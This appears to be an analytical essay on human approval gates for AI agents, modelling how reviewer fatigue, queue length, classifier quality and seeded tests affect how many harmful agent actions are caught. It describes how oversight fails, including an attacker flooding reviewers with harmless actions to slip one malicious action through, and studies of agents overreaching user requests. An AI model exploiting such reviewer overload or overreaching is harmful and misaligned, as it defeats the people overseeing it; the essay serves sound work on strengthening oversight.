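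Suppose two reviewers each have an hour and pick requests at random. The first catches 51% of the harmful requests they read if they spend ten seconds on each, and 78% if they spend 36 seconds (the formula is 80% × (1 − exp(−*t*/10)), where *t* is the time in seconds). The second has to open another file to understand a request, so they catch nothing in less than 30 seconds and 80% after that. The table shows what share of the fleet's harmful actions each would catch.

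| Requests read | Time for each | Danger shows quickly | Understanding takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 seconds | 8% | 8% |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 13% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 24% | 0% |

If reviewers can recognize harmful requests quickly, they catch more by glancing at an unread request than by spending another half minute on one they have already looked at. But if each request takes some minimum time to understand, a reviewer who divides an hour among too many will understand none of them. The table assumes that every request is equally likely to be harmful. When a screen selects which requests reach the reviewer, a longer queue contains a smaller share of harmful ones, so the best escalation rate depends on the screen as well as on reading time.

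Spreading attention also increases false refusals, which the table ignores. Suppose each request has four independent clues, each with a *d'* of 1, and checking a clue takes nine seconds. In an hour, a reviewer can check one clue in each of 400 requests or all four in each of 100. If they refuse 3% of the harmless requests they check either way, they catch 7.6% of the fleet's harmful actions by checking one clue and 5.5% by checking all four. But they wrongly refuse about 12 requests when checking one clue and about three when checking all four. If they were strict enough to wrongly refuse 12 when checking all four, they would catch 8.0% of harmful actions, slightly more than by checking one.

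Real queues mix quick and slow cases. A reviewer can recognise a command that erases a disk in seconds, but has to open another file to judge `make clean`. A sensible reviewer might skim everything and then return to whatever looked odd. Skimming 400 requests at three seconds each takes 20 minutes, which leaves time for 66 careful readings. The reviewer then acts as a second screen, and will still miss any harmful request that looks ordinary at a glance.

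More time helps only if the reviewer spends it on a check that could reveal the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault.

Time pressure may also make people's mistakes more serious. Jarmak cites a 2024 study of pathologists in which time pressure didn't make them follow wrong AI advice more often, but did make the resulting errors more severe. If the same happened with people approving agents' requests, reviewers could catch the same share of bad requests while the ones they missed did more harm.

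### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time comes from the US Patent Office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) covers over a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on each application, much of it searching for earlier inventions. The law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it has to grant the patent.

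Each promotion cuts the time a patent examiner gets per application by roughly 10–15%. From the lowest grade in the study to the highest, the allowance fell from 19.7 hours to 10.2 for an application about simple tools, and from 45.1 to 23.4 for one about artificial intelligence. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions, so the results don't simply reflect differences between lenient and strict people. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within each technical field, so senior examiners weren't just getting better applications.

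As the time per application roughly halved, the grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the researchers accounted for experience. The average grant rate was 68%. The additional patents also seem to have been weaker. Among about 172,000 patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, those from examiners at the highest grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than those from examiners at the lowest grade. These offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. They are an imperfect benchmark, so the result shows that the extra patents were of below-average quality, not that each one was invalid.

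Promotion can reduce supervision as well as time. The most senior examiners can sign off on their own decisions, so they may have become careless because fewer people were checking their work. But the grant rate also rose after earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal rules on supervision. It jumped with each promotion and eventually fell again as examiners spent longer at the same grade, which fits a sudden loss of time better than a gradual loss of diligence. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may also have relaxed their checks informally.

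Obviousness accounted for 45% of rejections on average, and its share fell by about 5 points between the lowest and highest examiner grades. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. The decline therefore suggests that examiners were missing evidence, and had not merely become more lenient. Because applications are presumed valid, a search that the examiner has no time to finish favours the applicant. An approval gate would have the same bias if reviewers had to justify refusals but not approvals.

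The size of the effect won't carry over to an approval step where people read each request for seconds rather than hours. Flawed patent applications are also common, with 72% receiving at least one obviousness rejection. Nobody knows which patents were truly invalid, so the study can't show what share of invalid applications examiners caught.

Frakes and Wasserman's estimates give a rough idea of how the value of reading time diminishes. They estimate that if all examiners had the time allowed at the lowest grade, the grant rate would fall by about 14 points to 54%, so 46% of applications would fail. Measured against that 46%, a rise of 10 to 19 points in the grant rate means that halving the time eliminated between about a fifth and two-fifths of refusals. An examiner with half the time per application can handle twice as many, and so would refuse more applications per hour, though some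 of those refusals may be mistaken.

That could be a reasonable trade for an office with a fixed budget and a long backlog, and Frakes and Wasserman don't claim that the Patent Office has struck the wrong balance. Courts can also strike down a bad patent later. A company whose agent has deleted the only copy of a database can't recover the data, so it has less reason to let reviewers miss more bad requests in exchange for a shorter queue.

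## Can asking for more approvals reduce safety?

A company worried about its agents can lower the screen's cut-off so that more actions wait for a person's approval. This could let more harm through if the longer queue makes reviewers worse at refusing harmful requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across several organisations, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when repeated requests wear down people's scrutiny until they approve by reflex, possibly long before a failure reveals it. Turan goes further and argues that, past some point, the more often a gate requires approval, the less harm it stops.

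### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Lowering the cut-off raises screen coverage, *s*, because some of the added requests are harmful.
2. Each further widening of the screen adds less coverage than the one before.
3. A longer queue lowers the reviewer catch rate, *q*.
4. At some escalation rate, the loss in *q* starts to outweigh the gain in *s*.

If all four are true, the overall catch probability, *s* × *q*, rises and then falls as the company escalates more, so its graph is an upside-down U.

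Lowering the cut-off can't reduce coverage, because every action already in the queue stays there. Returns almost certainly diminish, because a useful screen escalates the most suspicious actions first. With a screen whose *d'* is 2, the most suspicious 100 of 1,000 actions contain 76% of the harmful ones, and the least suspicious 500 contain only about 2%.

The claim that a longer queue lowers *q* is more open to doubt, though there are good reasons to believe it: harmful requests make up a smaller share of the queue, people may read less carefully late in a session, and each request gets less time. Whether asking for more approvals reduces safety depends on how much *q* falls. If reviewing every action instead of the most suspicious half lowered *q* by just 1%, reviewing everything would still stop more harm.

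### How far the catch rate can fall

Suppose a company widens its screen, so that coverage goes from *s*₁ to *s*₂ and the catch rate goes from *q*₁ to *q*₂. The gate stops more harm than before only if *s*₂ × *q*₂ is greater than *s*₁ × *q*₁, which means:

*q*₂ / *q*₁ > *s*₁ / *s*₂

For a small change, escalating more helps only while the percentage gain in *s* exceeds the percentage loss in *q*. For a large change, the gain has to exceed the loss by some margin. For example, a 20% fall in the catch rate cancels out a 25% gain in coverage, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

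With a screen whose *d'* is 2, raising the escalation rate from 1% to 5% raises coverage from 37% to 64%, so it improves safety unless *q* falls by more than 42%. At higher escalation rates, a smaller fall in *q* is enough to cancel the gain. That fall is 16% when the rate goes from 5% to 10%, 13% from 10% to 20%, 10% from 20% to 50%, and 2.3% from 50% to 100%.

Almost any effect of queue length on *q* is enough to show that a company with a decent screen shouldn't escalate everything. Showing that a particular company already asks too often is much harder, because someone would have to measure how *q* changes near its current escalation rate.

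### Three assumptions about attention

The table illustrates the argument with a fleet that takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful. The screen again has a *d'* of 2, the review budget is 100 requests a day, and a reviewer with plenty of time catches 80% of the harmful requests they see. The last three columns show the share of all harmful actions that the gate stops under different assumptions about attention.

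| Escalation rate | Screen coverage | Constant attention | Requests beyond 100 unread | Reading time shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 64% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 10% | 76% | 61% | 61% | 58% |
| 20% | 88% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| 50% | 98% | 78% | 16% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 8% | 21% |

Under constant attention, *q* stays at 80% however long the queue gets. In the next column, the reviewer reads 100 requests carefully and approves the rest unread. In the last column, the reviewer divides the available time equally among all requests, and *q* follows the same kind of reading-time curve as before, 0.8 × (1 − exp(−*t*/τ)). A careful review takes 3τ (tau), so if it takes 36 seconds, τ is 12 seconds.

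The three assumptions give nearly the same results up to an escalation rate of 10%. In that range the reviewer has time for every request, so most of the missed harmful actions are ones the screen didn't escalate, and widening the screen catches more of them. Beyond the review budget, the results differ widely. When the company escalates everything, the gate stops 80% of harmful actions if the reviewer stays attentive and 8% if the reviewer approves the excess requests unread.

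If the reviewer leaves the excess requests unread, the best escalation rate is the one that exactly fills the review budget. If the reviewer spreads the available time across all requests, the best rate is slightly higher, at about 12%, because the benefit of seeing more harmful actions outweighs the harm of reading a little faster. At any rate between 5% and 20%, the share of harmful actions stopped is within about 7 percentage points of the maximum, so a company that is unsure of its reviewers' limits loses little safety if its estimate is roughly right.

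These results assume that requests get approved when nobody has time to read them. If the system instead blocked every request beyond the first 100, escalating everything would stop 98% of harmful actions, but it would also stop about 900 harmless ones a day, which few companies would accept. Blocking by default also doesn't help when a hurried person clicks "approve" without reading.

Safety can rise and then fall as more actions are escalated, even if the reviewer's attention is perfect. The ideal reviewer described earlier never tires but becomes less ready to refuse as harmful requests get rarer. With this reviewer, the gate stops 35% of harmful actions at an escalation rate of 1%, 62% at 10% and 44% at 100%. The fall happens because the reviewer can't see how suspicious the screen rated each request, so that information is lost when everything is escalated.

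Hospitals offer some evidence about which assumption best describes real reviewers. Their software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings that they can override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than ten, and reported a greater loss of vigilance. That fits the argument, but the study compared different nurses and relied partly on their own reports. The extra alerts may also have been less useful, in which case the nurses were right to override them. The override rate also doesn't measure how many important warnings the nurses missed.

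Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms behind such results. Clinicians may be overloaded, either by too much work or by the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or they may have become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. At an approval gate, overload would be a reason to cut requests of any kind, while desensitisation would be a reason to cut repetitive ones. If approvers are becoming desensitised, a wider screen would do the most damage when it adds similar prompts.

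### The case for escalating widely

A longer queue doesn't reduce safety if the reviewer never tires and can see the screen's risk scores, because they can approve whatever the screen would have let through and use their own judgement on the rest. The ideal reviewer, given those scores and every action, would catch 73% of harmful actions, more than with any shorter queue.

Real people don't always tire, either. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Only 18 of them (0.7%) had accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower in the second half of the session than in the first. Average accuracy was 94.9%. But sorting photographs is easier than judging shell commands, and no category was rare, so we can infer little from this about how people look for one harmful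 request in a hundred.

The same researchers also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week. They took the pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, using how closely each report matched the senior doctor's final version as an indirect measure of accuracy. At a realistic size, the variation was too small to change which cases their system should hand to a person, so they had to exaggerate it to tell the methods apart. If the true variation is this small, a hospital gains little by planning around it.

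Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, is the closest test of whether extra requests lower *q*. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve all 18 actions. Another was asked to approve only ten that a language model had selected, including all seven overreaching ones. Coverage was therefore 100% in both groups, so any difference between them came from the reviewers.

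Seeing more requests did not make people less protective. Those who saw all 18 blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those who saw ten, even though they spent about 8 seconds on each request instead of 12. Many of the added requests were probably easy. The group that saw all 18 completed slightly fewer of the actions the task required, 94.1% compared with 96.9%.

The 5.7-point difference could be due to chance, and Yan designed the main tests to compare other conditions. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and 39% of all actions were overreach, so the study can't show what happens after a hundred routine prompts. Some of the overreach was mild. In the group that approved everything, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which may have been a sensible decision rather than a miss.

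In a third condition, people chose in advance whether to always allow, always ask about or never allow each of four kinds of action. They received 10.9 requests on average, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach, after statistical adjustment, than people who were asked about all 18 actions. They were asked about most of the overreach that got through, and approved it. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Part of that gap may reflect differences in who saw the requests, since people who chose "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people automatically read requests more carefully when they get fewer of them.

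Hiring more reviewers also makes wide escalation work, because it moves the company's results towards those in the constant-attention column. At the prices used earlier, each extra request costs about 1.90 dollars in reviewer time, delay and lost work, and the daily harmful action would cost 10,000 dollars. With enough reviewers, going from 100 to 200 requests a day costs 190 dollars and prevents about 900 dollars more harm. Going from 200 to 500 costs 570 dollars a day and prevents about 800 dollars more. Going from 500 to 1,000 costs 950 dollars a day and prevents only about 180 dollars more, so it pays only if the harmful action would cost more than about 52,000 dollars. Losing an important database could easily cost more.

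The quality of the screen matters just as much. If the screen can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, doubling the escalation rate always doubles coverage. When the reviewer divides their time equally among requests, halving the time per request reduces *q* by less than half, so it is best to review every action. The gate then stops 21% of harmful actions, compared with 8% at an escalation rate of 10%. If the reviewer instead approves the excess requests unread, the gate stops 8% at both rates.

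In general, the better the screen, the less a company should escalate. In the shared-time model, the best escalation rate is about 23% when the screen's *d'* is 1, 12% when it is 2, and 7% when it is 3. A company that has never tested its screen therefore has a reason to escalate more often than these rates.

Even a good screen may miss some kinds of harmful action. Suppose a tenth of harmful actions look no more suspicious than ordinary work. The least suspicious half of actions then contains about 7% of the harmful ones instead of 2%, so *q* could fall by about 7% before reviewing that half became counterproductive. Escalating widely therefore helps find what the screen misses, but it adds 500 requests a day, and a small random sample would do the same job with fewer.

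### Simulations of reviewers who tire

Turan tested the argument in June 2026 with a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests they have handled reaches their capacity. After that, each request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan ran the simulation at different escalation rates on 125 agent actions that a language model and a set of fixed rules had scored for risk.

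| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more danger than the best escalation rate did. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and no human reviewers took part. He acknowledges that the upside-down U follows directly from that assumption. The simulation shows what would happen if people tired in this way, which is useful for planning an experiment but isn't evidence that they do.

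The best escalation rates of 64% to 72% are also a poor guide for an ordinary fleet. Turan deliberately chose hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. Leaving an action out of the queue therefore usually meant letting a dangerous one through, so the best policy sent 80 requests to a reviewer with a capacity of ten. If we apply the same fatigue curve, with a capacity of 100, to the fleet and screen in the earlier table, the best escalation rate is about 11%. At that rate the gate stops 77% of harmful actions, compared with 30% when every action is escalated.

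Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to tire out a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the screen escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100, after which it became likely to succeed. A screen that escalates almost everything therefore lets an attacker overload the reviewer with fewer harmless actions, though again only if reviewers tire as Turan assumed.

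The idea of adjusting a system to a tiring reviewer comes from research on learning to defer. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built FALCON, a system that counts the cases a person has already handled. Their simulated people perform better during a short warm-up and later decline along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error when to ask them, within a limit on how often it can ask.

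Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images. Its accuracy, averaged over every way of dividing the work between person and machine, was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method. Here too, sharing the work was more accurate than leaving it all to the person or the machine when the simulated people tired, but not when their accuracy stayed high. Zhang and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not how often a rare harmful case got through.

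FALCON's researchers also used one decline measured in real people. In a 1997 study of mammogram readers, the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films in a row, a much slower decline than Turan assumed. If the decline was steady, readers averaged 75% over 50 films and 72% over 100, a relative loss of 4%. With the screen in the earlier table, going from 50 requests a day to 100 improves safety unless *q* falls by more than 16%, so a company whose reviewers tired at this rate would still be safer at 100. If the decline continued in a straight line, the best number would be around 200 a day, but the study covered only 100 films.

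People's accuracy declines in different ways. Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that tracks whether a person's recent answers were right, and tested it on the three workers whose accuracy had dropped most clearly. One was almost perfect for 120 images before their accuracy dropped sharply, while another had a brief lapse and recovered. When the researchers replayed the three workers' actual answers, the system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than one that didn't account for time, though the smallest gain could be chance. A fixed daily limit on requests would have worked badly for the worker who recovered, because it would have cut them off for good after a temporary problem. But tracking performance requires someone to check the reviewer's answers, which rarely happens at approval gates.

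### When users switch the gate off

Frequent approval requests can also lead some users to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and the files they work with. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, or "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts didn't give users enough information to decide.

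If *g* is the share of harmful actions that occur while the gate is still on, the overall catch probability becomes *g* × *s* × *q*. Suppose a company doubles its escalation rate from 10% to 20% and reviewers' attention does not decline. The gate should then stop 70% of harmful actions instead of 61%. That gain disappears if the extra prompts lead 13% of users to turn the gate off, assuming those users account for a typical share of harmful actions.

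The 290 reports can't show whether 13% is realistic. Users had little reason to file a report if they turned on automatic approval and had no trouble, or if they kept the gate on and caught a bad command. The reports do show that some people respond to too many prompts by turning the gate off. A company can prevent this by not letting them, but then it's relying on people who have already decided that the prompts aren't worth reading.

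### A trade-off between two real settings

We can estimate the trade-off for a real classifier from Anthropic's March 2026 figures for auto mode, again supposing that a person reviews whatever it flags. If a fleet of agents takes 1,000 actions a day, the strict setting (the fast first stage alone) would send the reviewer about 86 requests a day and flag 93.4% of harmful actions. The full pipeline would send about five requests and flag 83% of harmful actions.

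The strict setting is safer only if *q* falls by less than about 11% as the queue grows almost twentyfold, since 83 / 93.4 is 0.89. A reviewer who would catch 80% of the harmful requests in the short queue would have to catch at least 71% in the long one.

Whether more approvals would reduce safety depends largely on the size of the fleet. A reviewer who can carefully read 100 requests a day can handle all 86 from the strict setting, so that setting should stop more harmful actions if time is the only constraint. Its advantage disappears at about 1,300 actions a day if the reviewer approves the excess unread, and at about 1,600 if they divide their time equally among all requests. At 10,000 actions a day, the strict setting would send 858 requests, and the gate would stop between 9% and 22% of harmful actions, compared with 66% with the full pipeline.

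Because harmful requests are rarer in the long queue, asking for more approvals could start to reduce safety sooner. About 17% of the requests in the short queue would be harmful, but only 1.1% of those in the long one. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of targets that people found fell by a quarter when targets were made rare. That is more than twice the fall that would cancel out the strict setting's safety benefit, although the change in rarity was also larger in the experiment.

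A company whose agents make more requests than its reviewers can handle has alternatives to a longer queue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into the systems that agents act through, would set the escalation rate in advance, so that too many requests would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope addresses the cause by reducing the number of requests. Requiring a second approver makes the shortage of reviewers worse unless the company also hires more people, because every request then needs two careful readings. The proposal would also record each approval under a named person, which may discourage careless approvals, but it doesn't address the quality of that person's judgement.

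The comparison of the two settings is hypothetical. In the actual product, the classifier sends a refusal back to the agent, which usually tries a safer approach. The product asks a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Nobody has published a human catch rate for either queue, so the 11% is a limit to test against, not a prediction.

The miss rates also come from only 52 harmful actions, and the difference between the two settings is five or six actions. Because of sampling error alone, the fall in *q* that would cancel the strict setting's advantage could be anywhere from about 4% to 22%. In Anthropic's larger test, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. For leaks like these, the strict setting is safer only if *q* falls by less than 4%.

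*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic reported for the full pipeline, particularly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits. If these edits go unchecked at both settings, coverage falls by the same proportion at each. The 11% limit would stay the same, but the gate would stop less harm at either setting, and more careful reviewing couldn't make up the difference.

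## Measuring what a real approval gate adds

To test its reviewers against a limit like that 11%, a company needs to know what share of harmful requests they refuse, but it usually knows only what share of all requests they approve.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic accepts that most of Claude Code's permission prompts are probably for safe commands, but takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Careful reviewers could have the same approval rate if most of the commands were safe.

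In the running example, a reviewer with this approval rate refuses three of the day's 100 requests. On average, 0.9 of the 100 are harmful. A reviewer who catches all the harmful requests also refuses 2.1% of the harmless ones, while one who catches none refuses 3.0%, but both have the same approval rate. If a reviewer never refused a harmless request, going from catching no harmful requests to catching all of them would lower the approval rate only from 100% to 99.1%.

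An approval rate is more informative when harmful requests are common. In the short queue that Anthropic's full classifier pipeline would produce, about 17 requests in 100 would be harmful. A reviewer who approved 97 of every 100 requests would refuse only three, and so would approve at least 14 of the 17 harmful ones, or about 82%.

Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. In March 2026 Anthropic put it at 93%, so the share of prompts that users refused had more than halved by August. The agents may have improved, users may have stopped reading, or the two figures may cover different users and prompts.

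The rate also leaves out requests that never reach a person. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If the sessions without checks contain 25% of the harmful actions, a gate that stops 45% of harmful actions when on stops only 34% overall.

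The earlier *d'* estimate of about 0.8 for Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers combines their 13.6% catch rate with the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse, though the two groups were doing different work. The testers' *d'* would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of harmless prompts, but about 0.2, barely better than guessing, if they refused 10%.

### Planting imitation threats

A company can measure the catch rate with seeded tests, which are harmless imitations of harmful requests placed in the queue to see whether the reviewer refuses them. Airports in many countries already do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, by Mark Becker and colleagues, describes how screeners learn at once that a threat they spotted was a test. Screeners whose monthly score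 falls below a set standard have to retrain.

Approving a seeded request must not cause damage. Jarmak warns that a test becomes an incident if a reviewer's mistake can change a live system. Anthropic's vendor avoided this by changing only the prompt's text.

If the company places an imitation directly in the reviewer's queue, the test measures *q*. If the imitation enters earlier, as an action the agent appears to propose, it also has to get past the screen, so the test measures *s* × *q*. Jarmak also recommends checking that an action needs new approval if the agent modifies it, and that a refusal blocks every route to the same action. For example, correctly refusing a deletion doesn't help if the agent can run it through another tool.

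The imitations have to resemble harm that could really happen. A command that uploads passwords to an invented server called `evil.example` mostly tests whether the reviewer notices the obviously fake name. Near misses from the company's own records are better material because they arose from real work. It also helps to give each imitation a harmless twin, as Wu and colleagues did when they tested Caper, because a reviewer who refuses both has not told the harmful request from the harmless one.

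For each test, the company should record whether the reviewer refused it, what kind of harm it imitated, where it came in the queue and how long the reviewer spent on it. The company should also record how often the reviewer wrongly refused ordinary requests over the same period, because a rise in refused tests could just mean that the reviewer has become stricter.

Turan argues that a reviewer may read a malicious action carefully when it is the fifth request of the day but approve it reflexively when it is the three-hundredth. Tests should therefore appear at random positions in the queue, and each reviewer should get both early and late ones over time. Comparing each reviewer's early and late results avoids the problem in the tester experiment, where the fastest clickers may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts.

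Reading time is informative mainly when it is very short. If a reviewer approves 40% of long scripts within a second, they can't have read those scripts. A longer time doesn't show that they understood the request, and a shorter one can mean that the screen presents it better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully.

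Reviewers' confidence is an even worse substitute for a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the study mentioned earlier of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, some participants saw evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it. In a preliminary study with 12 people, users accepted plausible work without checking it thoroughly and realised this only later.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, recommends measuring how well the person intervenes and how well the system recovers, as well as detection. It also notes that if an agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, the prompt is only a notification. A seeded test would count refusing such a request as a catch, even though the refusal prevents nothing.

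### How many tests a company needs

If a reviewer catches a share *q* of *n* independent tests, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

With 100 tests and a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests. The last column of the table shows how low the true catch rate could plausibly be if the reviewer caught every test.

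| Number of tests | Margin around a 50% catch rate | Lowest plausible rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 89% |
| 100 | 10 points | 97% |
| 400 | 5 points | 99.3% |

A hundred tests are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of the harm from one who catches an eighth, but too few to compare kinds of harm. If the company divides the tests equally among deletions, data leaks and three other categories, each category gets 20 tests and a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

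Measuring a decline takes more tests. Anthropic reported a fall from 17% to 5% over a session. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same change, a company would need about 105 tests early in sessions and another 105 late in sessions. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 390 tests at each point.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Suppose a company gives ten tests to each of ten reviewers, and five of them catch everything while the other five catch nothing. The overall score of 50% describes those ten people well, but as an estimate for future hires it has a margin of error of about 31 points, because the company has sampled only ten people.

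False refusals are easier to measure because harmless requests are plentiful. In the running example, the queue receives almost 500 of them in five days, enough to estimate a 2% false refusal rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Someone still has to check that the refused requests were harmless.

### How tests change the reviewer

If five of the 100 requests a reviewer has time for each day are seeded tests, the reviewer can read only 95 real ones. If the company leaves out the five least suspicious real requests, screen coverage falls only slightly, from 90% to about 89.5%.

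A larger problem is that the tests make harmful requests seem more common. With five tests a day in the running example's queue, the apparent base rate in the queue rises from 0.9% to 5.9%. Suppose the reviewer can't tell the tests from real threats, weighs the two kinds of error as before and adjusts fully to the new mix. By the threshold formula given earlier, their catch rate rises from 50% to 83%, and their false refusal rate from 2% to 13%. The company would measure 83% and might conclude that its reviewer had been catching that share of harmful requests before the tests began.

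Even one test a day would raise this reviewer's catch rate to 64%. One test every ten days would raise it only to 52%, but collecting 100 results would take 1,000 days with one reviewer, or 50 days with twenty. Anthropic's experiment tested each of 1,053 people only once, so none of them could learn from earlier tests to expect more.

If the company keeps testing permanently, the change is a benefit as well as a distortion. The reviewer would actually catch 83% of harmful requests, but would also wrongly refuse about 12 harmless ones a day instead of two. In four visual search experiments published in January 2026, Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets have this effect.

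In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the real displays, and participants got no feedback on any real display. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to the 250 real ones. Half of the participants saw the extra displays together in the middle, and half of those displays contained a T. The other participants saw them at random points, always with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the real displays than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

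In the fourth experiment, with 81 people, the share of real targets missed fell moderately, from 31.3% to 25.6%. The benefit didn't depend on feedback, although people who received feedback did better overall. The researchers conclude that the planted targets worked mainly by making people expect more targets of that kind.

Improvement on one kind of target didn't carry over to another. In the second experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os, and the reverse was true when all the planted targets were Os. When a letter made up only a fifth of the planted targets, people improved only slightly at finding it.

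The third experiment tracked 32 people's eye movements and suggested a reason. Participants tended to look first at items resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. With planted targets, the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but they were no better at recognising the targets they had looked at.

A company that plants only deletion commands may therefore make its reviewers better at catching deletions but not leaks. Its measured catch rate would then overstate how well they catch the kinds of harmful command it hadn't planted. Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could plant every kind of threat often enough, but they think a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might help people look for weapons in general. A varied set of dangerous commands might help reviewers in the same way, but nobody has tested that. Ts and Os are also much easier to recognise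 than harmful commands, and a target that appears in one display out of ten is far from rare.

As in many vigilance experiments, false alarms were too rare to show whether people became more sensitive or just less strict.

An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), shows what can happen when harmless items look more like targets. It compared planting targets with the practice of having two people read every mammogram and a third settle disagreements. With planted targets, one person viewed each image and used the time saved to view extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and why they were there.

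Most participants were students with no training in mammography. When they searched for letters, the planted targets increased catches, and there was weak evidence of a higher *d'*. When they searched for fuzzy discs resembling tumours, catches rose again, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and *d'* was about the same as with double screening. The researchers had hoped to go on to a large clinical trial but decided they couldn't recommend one.

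Only 14 people did the initial screening in each experiment, so the estimates are rough. Still, approval requests are probably more like the discs than the letters, since a command that deletes a disposable folder closely resembles one that deletes source code. This evidence suggests that seeded tests are unlikely to replace a second reviewer, but they can measure the catch rate. A company that can tolerate more false refusals can also use them to make reviewers less reluctant to refuse.

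### What a person adds to a classifier

Many gates already have an automated check, so a company may want to know how much a person adds to it. Anthropic's tester experiment allows a rough answer because its auto mode classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. Anthropic reports how many commands each refused and how often only one of them did, so the other combinations can be found by subtraction.

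| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. If a refusal from either a tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped. Human review would therefore have added one catch for every 176 dangerous commands.

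If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, and the total would have been 90.5%. They refused six, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. With so few refusals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is below 14.6%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

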